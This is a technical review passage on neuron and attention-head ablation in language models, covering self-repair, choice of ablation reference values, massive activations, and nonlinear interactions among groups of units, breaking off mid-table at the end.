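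Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated text, using a million tokens for many of the models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, so a fixed rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" does not fit their data. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

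Some of the repair came from normalisation, which scales up the rest of the stream when an ablation shortens it. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, normalisation made up for around 30% of that effect, on average across many layers. Elsewhere, Rushing and Nanda describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair instead. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, normalisation would account for 0.15 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second. They treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme ratios to get a usable average.

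As with the entropy neurons, most of this compensation comes early as the component is turned down if its output is at right angles to the rest of the stream. If the output mostly points along the stream, the compensation grows more evenly. Rushing and Nanda suspect that this alignment is common for heads that strongly support the answer.

Single neurons also compensated. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. The shape of the compensation could therefore differ between prompts even when the same component was ablated.

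### Weakening three heads by degrees

These studies removed components completely, so they can't show how compensation grows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* includes an experiment that can, using the task on which researchers first found self-repair. GPT-2 Small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Eight others, called backup name movers, contribute more when the first three are missing.

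The experiment multiplied the outputs of all three name movers by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. It measured the answer margin (the right name's logit minus the other name's), the size of the backup heads' outputs, and how much further the margin fell when a backup head was also ablated. Matched random heads served as controls.

| Share of the name movers removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
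| Answer margin | 2.583 | 2.502 | 2.441 | 2.398 | 2.357 |
| Share of the full loss | 0% | 36% | 63% | 82% | 100% |
| Output size, backup heads (intact = 1) | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |
| Output size, random heads (intact = 1) | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 | 1.005 | 1.006 |
| Further loss from ablating a backup head | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Further loss from ablating a random head | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.014 | −0.019 | −0.023 |

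Full ablation lowers the margin by 0.226. The first quarter of the removal lowers it by 0.081, about 36% of the full effect, and the first half lowers it by 0.142, about 63%. The proportional prediction gives 0.057 and 0.113, which are too low by 30% and 20%, but its sign is right at every step. The experiment can't test rank order because it weakened only one set of heads.

The curve is never more than 0.03 from the straight line, which is tiny compared with the margin of about 2.6. The paper gives no error bars for the five margins, and in its main experiment the same full ablation lowered the margin by 0.28 instead of 0.226. The steps shrink steadily (0.081, 0.061, 0.043 and 0.041), which suggests that the bend is real, but the exact percentages could easily change with another set of prompts.

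The backup heads' output size and importance rose almost evenly, by 0.036 to 0.039 and by 0.014 or 0.015 at each step. The random heads, by contrast, barely changed in size and became slightly less important. This raises the question of why the margin does not change evenly too.

The size of the cancelled effect may explain why the curve bends. The paper separately measured the combined direct effect of the three name movers at 2.52, about eleven times the loss from ablating them. If that effect shrinks evenly, each quarter of the removal takes away 0.63. Since the margin fell by only 0.08 in the first quarter and 0.04 in the last, the compensation must have been about 0.55 in the first and 0.59 in the last. A 7% increase in compensation was enough to halve the net loss. Because the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a slight unevenness in either one can bend the curve noticeably.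 The same near-cancellation can mislead attribution patching.

The backups supply only part of this compensation. When the name movers were fully ablated, the eight backups' direct effect rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The direct effect of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39, which means that many heads that had worked against the right name did so less. The slight acceleration could come from those heads, from the MLPs or from normalisation.

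Two further tests suggest that the backups' response helps preserve the answer. With the name movers ablated, holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57. Preventing normalisation from rescaling the stream left about 81% of the backups' growth in importance intact, so normalisation explains only a minor part of that growth.

This evidence comes from attention heads in one small model on one task. A head writes a vector whose direction depends on the input, whereas a neuron always writes along the same line. Weakening three strong heads together is also a much larger intervention than weakening a typical neuron. The result shows that near-complete self-repair can make a proportional prediction too low for mild changes, but not how often this happens with neurons.

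### Does compensation wait for a threshold?

If compensation began only after some minimum loss, the first part of a reduction would have its full direct effect. Turning the three name movers down by a quarter would then lower the margin by 0.63. The margin fell by only 0.08, so most of the compensation was already happening by that point. In this case, the test rules out a single late threshold for the whole system, but not a threshold below 25%. It also doesn't rule out different thresholds for different heads or prompts, since averaging over them could produce a nearly straight line.

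A backup component that has no effect in the intact model can still compensate in proportion to any reduction in the main path, with no threshold. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses such a case in a proof. The main path supplies a fraction $q$ of some contribution to the output, and the backup supplies the remaining $1 - q$. At $q = 1$ the backup adds nothing, so ablating it changes nothing. When $q$ falls to 0.9, the backup supplies 0.1.

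The best evidence on neurons comes from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They paired each true statement with a false version and moved these core neurons in quarter steps from their activations on one statement to those on the other. At each step they measured how much various later units, most of them neurons, pushed the model toward or away from the right verdict.

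Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" initially worked against the right verdict by 2.1 logits, summed over the two statements, but supported it by 1.1 once the core neurons had moved all the way. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that counterweights oppose the core neurons all the time, not just when something breaks, and that an ablation merely removes that opposition, as in the erasure example.

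The measured responses were close to straight lines, without the flat stretch and later rise that a threshold would produce. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three of the five steps and used it to predict the other two, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range of responses. Curves fitted the points better than straight lines did, so the responses bend slightly. Normalisation contributed at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results are compatible because deleting an activation shortens the stream, while replacing it with one from another statement may not.

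This experiment tested the range between a neuron's activations on the two statements, which includes zero only if those activations have opposite signs. It therefore doesn't trace the path from full strength to zero. Beyond the tested range, most responses levelled off, and the verdict became harder to extrapolate. In Gemma, moving the core neurons by the full distance between their two activations lowered the verdict on true statements by 2.85 logits, but the fourth move of the same size lowered it by 0.54. In Llama-3-8B, the effect grew slightly instead, from 2.07 logits for the first move to 2.70 for the fourth. Multiplying the first move's effect by four would overstate the total in Gemma by two thirds and understate it in Llama by 13%.

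Ahmad and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 Small and the name-copying task, where they gradually altered two of the name movers. Of the ten later heads they examined, seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Two barely responded. The remaining head's response was clearly curved, falling and then rising. This head depended on the name movers largely through another counterweight, and when they controlled that intermediate head as well, the curve became almost straight. Compensation can therefore be nonlinear when one compensating component reacts to another, even if most of the individual links are close to linear.

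Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. As it did so, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the copied token suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained, so further losses could hardly be offset this way. This is the early-finish pattern from the invented example. However, the paper removed whole heads, and switching off a single neuron may never use up the available compensation.

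None of these experiments rules out a component that responds only when an ablation is nearly complete. Ahmad and colleagues say their results leave this possibility open, and they chose units whose write vectors visibly promote or suppress words about truth, which could have missed such a component. A direct test would weaken a neuron in small steps twice, once normally and once with all later components held at their outputs in the intact model. The difference between the two curves at each step is the compensation. Plotting it separately for each prompt would show a threshold that an average hides.

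## What the neuron is set to, and on which inputs

The gradual experiments above differed in their end points. One turned attention heads down towards zero, while Ahmad and colleagues moved neurons towards their activations on a different statement. "Half strength" therefore means something different in each case, and a full ablation can be a guide only to milder changes towards the same end point.

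### Every ablation has an end point

Suppose an ablation replaces a neuron's activation $a$ with a reference value $c$. A milder version of the same ablation moves the activation part of the way there:

$$a_{\text{new}} = c + s(a - c)$$

At $s = 1$ the neuron is intact, and at $s = 0$ its activation $a$ is replaced by the reference value $c$. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary rescaling, and setting $c$ to the neuron's average gives the mild version of mean ablation. The residual stream changes by $-(1-s)(a-c)v$, so for a given $s$ the size of the change is proportional to the distance between $a$ and $c$.

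Take a neuron that averages 5 and has an activation of 6 on the current input. Zeroing it removes 6 units, and mean ablation removes 1. Going halfway gives an activation of 3 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. If $P(a)$ is the output as a function of the activation, the two response curves are

$$M_{\text{zero}}(s) = P(6s), \qquad M_{\text{mean}}(s) = P(5 + s)$$

The second curve is the top sixth of the first, stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1. Full mean ablation therefore has the same effect as scaling the activation to 5/6, and does not measure the effect of lower activations.

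The two ablations can even change the activation in opposite directions. On an input where the same neuron has an activation of 4, zeroing lowers it by 4, while mean ablation raises it by 1, to the mean of 5. If a higher activation favors the right answer, zeroing hurts that answer and mean ablation helps it. Averaging over inputs makes the problem worse, because if the logit gap rises with the activation at the same rate on every input, the increases and decreases from mean ablation cancel exactly. Its average effect is then zero, however much the neuron matters to individual answers.

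The proportional prediction tends to work better when the reference value $c$ is close to the neuron's activation $a$, because the second derivative of the response curve is $(a-c)^2P''$ by the chain rule. For the activation of 6, the curvature is about 36 times smaller for mean ablation than for zeroing, if $P''$ is similar throughout. The full effect is only about six times smaller, so the relative error is also about six times smaller.

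### Values the network never meets

A common objection to zeroing a neuron is that zero may be a value it never takes. Later layers have then had no training on that value, and part of the measured damage comes from how they respond to it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* divides the damage into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the activation conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement value conveys instead, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that no training input produced.

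Spoofing matters for extrapolation because a mild change may not cause any. Suppose the neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 7 in ordinary text. Each unit removed raises the loss by 0.02, and moving the activation outside its usual range raises the loss by a further 0.05 times the square of the distance outside it.

| Scale factor | Activation | Damage from lost information | Damage from unfamiliar value | Total | Proportional prediction |
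|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The prediction is about four times too high for halving the neuron and nearly eight times too high for the 10% reduction.

Whether zero is a typical activation depends on the neuron. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, at least half of a layer's neurons have an activation of exactly zero on a typical input. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the activations of "attention neurons", the individual entries of an attention head's output before its final projection. Most of these neurons had activations spread evenly around zero, but a minority did not. The activations of one neuron in the language model RoBERTa had two peaks, neither at zero.

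A value can also be common overall but unusual for a particular input. If a neuron is zero on most text but always active on French text, setting it to zero on French text contradicts what the model has otherwise computed about the language.

### Looking for a better constant

Mean ablation avoids some of these problems, but the mean can also be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. Resampling always gives a value the neuron does take, but that value may carry misleading information about the input it came from.

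Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. They find that value by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. They reason that a neuron has a default value when nothing relevant is present, and that moving it away from that default adds noise. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zeroing. Resampling from random inputs lowered it to between 18% and 27%. Peak ablation wasn't the best method in every test. In an image model, the differences between peak ablation, mean ablation and zeroing were too small to rank them, and with a random 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons ablated, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

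Optimal ablation searches for the constant directly. If $F(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $x$ and $F_c(x)$ is its prediction with the component set to $c$, the optimal value is

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(F_c(x), F(x))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two predictions are apart. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A replacement drawn at random does the average damage of the constants it might land on, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. In practice, the search starts from the mean and adjusts $c$ by gradient descent.

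The main comparison in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* covers attention heads and whole MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on the name-copying task. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from a matched counterfactual prompt, which has different names in place of the originals.

| Ablation method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
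|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using the optimal constant instead of zero would avoid about 89% of the damage without giving the model any more information about the input. The paper attributes all of this excess damage to spoofing. The true share could be higher, because the optimal constant may still mislead the model.

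Single neurons probably fare better than this. For a small change, KL divergence grows with the square of the displacement. If all inputs are equally sensitive, a neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average KL divergence proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

Mean ablation is then optimal, and resampling does exactly twice as much damage. The damage from zeroing depends on how far the neuron's mean is from zero. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, zeroing does 26 times the damage of mean ablation, but with a mean of 0 the two are identical. The measured components fit this only partly. Resampling did roughly twice the damage of mean ablation, but the optimal constant was about three times better than the mean, so the approximation doesn't hold for whole heads and MLP layers.

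Within that range, moving the activation part of the way multiplies the average KL divergence by $(1-s)^2$ for any reference value $c$, so the choice of $c$ changes the size of the curve but not its shape. The choice starts to affect the shape when one end point is far enough away to put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach.

### Massive activations

Zeroing and mean ablation disagree most sharply on a few enormous single entries of the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They are not outputs of MLP neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in a layer's residual stream on a short text were massive. They appeared on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557, while a typical entry was about 0.2.

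Sun and colleagues set these entries to zero in the layer where they first appeared. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, went to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same entries to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary entries did no harm.

The largest entry has a standard deviation of only 141, so mean ablation typically changes it about 18 times less than zeroing does. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as fixed biases, constants that the model needs but carry almost no information about the text. Zeroing shows that the model depends on the constant, and mean ablation shows that the small variations around it hardly matter.

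The damage from zeroing varies widely between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more of them. These are some of their perplexities on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
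| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which models would collapse.

In at least one model, a single neuron may produce the massive activations almost by itself. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations of LLaMA-3.2-1B to the MLP in its second layer. When one entry of that MLP's input is large, neuron 1,417 supplies 99.98% of the sum of the neurons' squared contributions. On the first token of one random sequence that entry was 8.8, while on the other four tokens it was between −0.8 and 1.0. Zeroing neuron 1,417 on the first token should therefore be about as damaging as zeroing the massive activations themselves, though this is an inference from the weights and they did not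 test it.

The choice of inputs to average over also matters for that neuron. If it is strongly active on only one token in a text of 4,096, its mean over all tokens is close to zero, so mean ablation would break the model just as zeroing does. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging first tokens separately from the rest.

Because of normalisation, halving a massive activation would probably have very little effect. Suppose the massive entries give the first token's stream a component 50 times as long as everything else in it. By the alignment formula for normalised streams, the cosine between the stream and that component is 0.9998. Halving the component lowers the cosine to 0.9992, and even removing 90% lowers it only to 0.98, so later layers would receive almost the same input. Removing the last 10% takes the cosine to zero and would cause nearly all of the damage, so the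 proportional prediction would be very inaccurate here.

Turning down the neuron's input is a different intervention. A gated neuron multiplies two measures of how well its input matches its weights, and a large input entry scales both. Mao and colleagues prove that the MLP's output grows with the square of that entry once it is large enough, so halving the entry would cut the output to about a quarter.

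Mildly reducing the influence of massive activations can also have the opposite effect to removing them. Massive activations draw attention heads towards the first token, creating an attention sink. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) weakened this pattern by masking some dimensions of the attention heads' input. Scores for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on five benchmarks. They argue for reducing the sinks moderately rather than removing them. The gains are small and masking isn't rescaling, but anyone extrapolating from the collapse under zeroing would have predicted lower scores.

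### Disagreement over which component is responsible

The reference value can also change which component a researcher identifies as the cause of an effect. In May 2026, an experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing attention head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head in that layer. Mean-ablating the same head raised the activation by 7%. Head 2 produced the largest change under mean ablation, a 14% rise, but had almost no effect when zeroed.

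The experimenter concluded that the apparent circuit was an artefact of zeroing, since no head outputs exactly zero during training. That conclusion may be premature, because the means came from the same 2,000 test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 writes a similar signal whenever it detects a repetition, its mean over those sequences retains some of that signal, and mean ablation doesn't fully remove it. Averaging over ordinary text instead would help to test the conclusion. The experiment covered one layer of one model and compared only full ablations.

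Mean ablation can give less consistent results than zeroing. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied 54 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. When they ablated the neurons most associated with helpfulness or harmlessness, the effects of mean ablation had "substantially higher variance across models", so they zeroed the neurons instead. In models trained for harmlessness, zeroing the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average.

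This is a fair practical argument for zeroing if the aim is to compare models, but it doesn't show that zeroing measures importance more accurately. Tanwar and Atanasova selected neurons with high average activations, so zeroing moves all of them a long way in the same direction. That could cause consistent damage even if much of it came from the unusual activation values.

### Contrast and level

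Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives an exact account of one such disagreement, between ablating a component and patching it with its value from another input. In his idealised model, each component $i$ adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input, and the decision is the sign of a linear score. One unit of component $i$ changes the score by $\beta_i$. On input $B$, the two interventions then change the score by

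$$\text{patching from } A:\ \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation}:\ -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

The effect of patching a neuron depends on the contrast between its activations on the two inputs, while the effect of zeroing it depends on its activation level on one of them. Either can be large while the other is small. For example, a neuron with an activation of 6 on $A$ and 5 on $B$ has a contrast of 1 and a level of 5 on $B$, so patching makes it look minor and zeroing it on $B$ makes it look important.

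The reverse also happens, where patching a component changes the decision but ablating it does not. Suppose two components each contribute 2 to the score on $A$ and −1 on $B$, and nothing else contributes. The score on $B$ is −2. Patching either component from $A$ raises it to +1 and reverses the decision, while ablating either one raises it only to −1. Each component is therefore enough to control the answer under the patching test, though neither is needed under the ablation test. Nothing in the model responds to the ablation, so this is not self-repair, although it looks like it.

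Each of these curves is straight, so a full patch predicts half a patch and a full ablation predicts half an ablation. But accounting for curvature is not enough to predict the effect of a patch from that of an ablation, or the reverse, because that requires measuring the activation on both inputs.

In this theory, ablation edits the weights to delete one term of the sum. For a neuron, this means setting it to zero on every input. The theory assumes that the other components don't react. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial task, using 39 combinations of removed parts. The idealised model predicted the edited networks less well where the parts interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations showed a sharp dividing line between good and bad predictions, but the other 25 did not.

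### The two sides of a gated neuron

The sign of an activation matters as well as its level. A gated neuron's activation is $\text{Swish}(g)\cdot u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the two matches. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to between about −0.28 and 0, so the activation is positive when $g$ and $u$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows typical texts for each of the four sign combinations.

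One example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose write vector promotes the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens, $g$ was positive and $u$ was negative, so the neuron suppressed "again". The strongest of these cases came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". On 17.3% of tokens, both were negative, which gives a positive activation that promotes "again". The largest activations of this kind often came where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once". Because Swish squashes negative values, a tool that kept only the strongest activations overall could easily miss these positive ones.

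Turning this neuron down therefore makes "again" more likely on some texts and less likely on others, so an ablation on one kind of text predicts the wrong sign for the other. Mean ablation can also reverse the neuron's effect on a single input. Suppose the neuron averages −2 and has an activation of +1 on the current input. Moving the activation towards the mean weakens the neuron's effect until $s = 2/3$, where the activation reaches zero. Moving it further makes the neuron suppress the word it was promoting. Full mean ablation moves the activation by 3 units, three times as far as zeroing it.

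Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, so the result of ablating a pole on one input may generalise to other inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

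### Deleting only the weak activations

Strong and weak activations of the same pole can differ in meaning too. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations also occur for other voyages and steam engines. An intervention could remove the weak activations and leave the strong ones intact. Like halving, this is mild, but it sets $s = 0$ on some inputs and $s = 1$ on the rest. Methods that suppress a neuron only within a chosen range of activations work this way.

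Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested a deletion of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's selected experts and zeroed the other 92.2%, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. The paper also discusses restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the deletion had impaired reasoning despite the small rise in average loss.

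The 92.2% excludes the shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every token and that the test didn't alter. Counting that block, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. In inneratom-ai's own tests, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

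Zeroing only a neuron's weak activations can do far less damage than halving all its activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on 5% of tokens and 0.2 on the other 95%, and its effect on KL divergence grows with the square of the change in activation. Zeroing it only where it is weak changes its activation on 95% of tokens but causes about 1% of the damage of zeroing it everywhere. Halving it everywhere causes 25% of that damage.

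The same arithmetic applies to the choice of test prompts. Zeroing this neuron on a token where its activation is 0.2 has 1/1,600 of the effect of zeroing it where its activation is 8. An ablation test on text that never activates the neuron strongly would show almost no effect, even though halving the activation from 8 to 4 on other text would have 400 times the effect of zeroing it at 0.2.

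## When several neurons are changed together

Deleting a model's weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, changes thousands of neurons on every token. The proportional prediction can fail for a group like that even if each neuron's own response curve is straight, because the effect of weakening one neuron can depend on how strong the others are. When it does, the group's response curve bends.

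### Additive, redundant and synergistic neurons

Suppose that zeroing neuron A alone lowers the output measure by $E_A$, zeroing neuron B alone lowers it by $E_B$, and zeroing both lowers it by $E_{AB}$. The interaction between them is

$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

If $I$ is zero, the effects are additive. If it is positive, the neurons are redundant, meaning that each can partly replace the other. If it is negative, they are synergistic, meaning that removing either one destroys much of what they do together. The table shows three invented pairs in which zeroing both neurons causes a loss of 8 points.

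| Pair | Zero A | Zero B | Zero both | Interaction | Halve both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Synergistic | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 | 6 |

The last column assumes that each neuron's curve is straight at every strength of the other neuron. The damage at scale factors $s_A$ and $s_B$ is then

$$(1-s_A)E_A + (1-s_B)E_B + (1-s_A)(1-s_B)\,I$$

so halving both neurons costs half the sum of the single effects plus a quarter of the interaction. The proportional prediction from the joint ablation is 4 for all three pairs. That is twice the true damage for the redundant pair and two thirds of it for the synergistic one.

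A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time would dismiss both neurons in the redundant pair as unimportant. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a similar case in a real model, because they matter more once the name mover heads are ablated.

Halving a redundant pair can also have no effect. Suppose an answer needs one unit of support and each neuron supplies one unit, so that the output is $\min(1,\ s_A + s_B)$. Zeroing either neuron leaves one unit, and so does halving both. If both are turned down together, the output falls only once they drop below half strength. This pair breaks the assumption behind the table, because A's curve is flat when B is at full strength but has a corner when B is halved.

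The damage curve can bend more for larger groups. If any one of $n$ neurons is enough to prevent the damage and the straight-line assumption holds, scaling all of them to $s$ causes a fraction $(1-s)^n$ of the full damage. Halving them causes 25% of the full damage for two neurons, 6% for four and 0.1% for ten. In general, the second derivative of a group's curve contains one term for each neuron and two for each pair. For 100 neurons, single-neuron experiments can measure 100 of these terms but not the other 9,900. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that their predictions got worse as they shifted more neurons together.

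### A few critical units

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin and colleagues searched 21 language models for the smallest set of units whose removal ruins the model. They added random noise 100 times to the vectors representing the input tokens and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. Then they zeroed units in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

Zeroing three units was enough to nearly eliminate a correct answer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738 with one unit zeroed, 0.457 with two and 0.000005 with all three. The log-odds also dropped suddenly, by 1.2 when the second unit was zeroed and by another 12.0 when the third was, so the change doesn't look abrupt only because it is measured in probabilities.

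For two smaller models, they zeroed every possible subset of four critical units. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

| Units zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, zeroing all four units raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 126 times the sum of the increases from zeroing each one alone. In the 3B model, the effect of a single ablation can even have the wrong sign. Zeroing one of the units alone improves perplexity slightly, from 13.47 to 13.44, but zeroing it after the other three raises perplexity from 18.6 to 386,563. Qin and colleagues call this a cooperative effect, though by the definition above it is extreme redundancy.

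Not every model fails so abruptly. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45 units to reach the tenfold threshold, and its perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101.

The paper doesn't define its critical units precisely, but most belong to the output of the "down-projection", the matrix that holds the write vectors, so they are probably not neurons in the usual sense. Each output of that matrix is one entry of the vector that the whole MLP adds to the residual stream. Zeroing an output removes that entry from every neuron's write vector and leaves the other entries unchanged.

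One control experiment, which is closer to ordinary neuron ablation, zeroed outputs of the "up-projection". Each output is one of the two numbers that a gated neuron multiplies, so zeroing it silences the neuron. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing 10 random neurons left perplexity at 17.9. Silencing 1,000 raised it to 113 on average, with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 random draws. A few draws must have caused most of the increase, presumably because they included an important neuron or combination of neurons.

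A single neuron could produce all four critical units in that model. Mao and colleagues traced the model's massive activations to one neuron in the second layer. If the four units are entries that neuron writes, zeroing it would remove them all. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the slides for *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* link the critical units to "super weights", individual weights in the same matrix whose removal can cripple a model.

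### Turning the critical units down

Qin and colleagues also rescaled the full critical sets, which had seven units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and three in the DeepSeek model. They tried eight scale factors to check that zero was the most harmful. For each perplexity, the table adds the corresponding share of the full rise in loss.

| Scale factor | Llama perplexity | Share of full rise in loss | DeepSeek perplexity | Share of full rise in loss |
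|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 41% | 12.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 5.54 | 0% | 7.97 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | −0.03% | 7.90 | −0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 0.7% | 9.91 | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 44% | 11,940 | 92% |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 100% | 21,948 | 100% |
| −1 | 25.8 | 11% | 126 | 35% |
| −5 | 189 | 26% | 401 | 49% |

This is the clearest measured failure of the proportional prediction in a language model. Scaling the units to 0.5 causes 0.7% of the full damage in one model and 2.8% in the other, while the proportional prediction is 50%. Scaling them to 0.8 very slightly improves both models, although the prediction is that it would damage them. The damage rises steeply somewhere between 0.5 and 0.3, but the experiment tested no values in between.

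The sudden collapse as more units are zeroed didn't guarantee a sudden collapse as the whole set is scaled down. Zeroing three fully redundant units that follow the $(1-s)^n$ rule also does no damage until the last one is zeroed. Yet if all three were scaled down together, the damage would rise fairly gently, from 12.5% of the full damage at a scale factor of 0.5 to 34% at 0.3. In the DeepSeek model, the share jumped from 3% to 92% over the same range. The threshold in scale factor is therefore a separate finding, and it applies to the whole set. Qin and colleagues didn't report what happens when only one of the units is turned down.

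Reversing the sign of every critical unit does far less harm than scaling the units by 0.3, so the models' performance seems to depend more on the size of these units' values than on their sign. Massive activations might behave like this, because a very large entry still dominates the stream after normalisation even when it is halved, and if several entries are massive, any one of them may be enough. But the simplest version of this explanation predicts a collapse only well below 0.3. Removing normalisation from one layer at a time didn't prevent the collapse either, though the other layers were still normalising.

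### One score per component

For most random groups, effects add up much better than this. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, made the case with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). They zeroed a random few percent of a network's components, recorded the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and repeated this at least 50,000 times with different random sets. For each input, a linear regression then gave every component one score, $w_i$, such that

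$$\text{predicted lead} = b + \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} w_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. The formula has no interaction terms, so it can only work if effects are roughly additive. They tested it on new random sets and compared it with two ways of getting scores from one component at a time. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual leads in two image classifiers.

| Network | Share of components zeroed | COAR | Sum of single ablations | Sum of gradient estimates |
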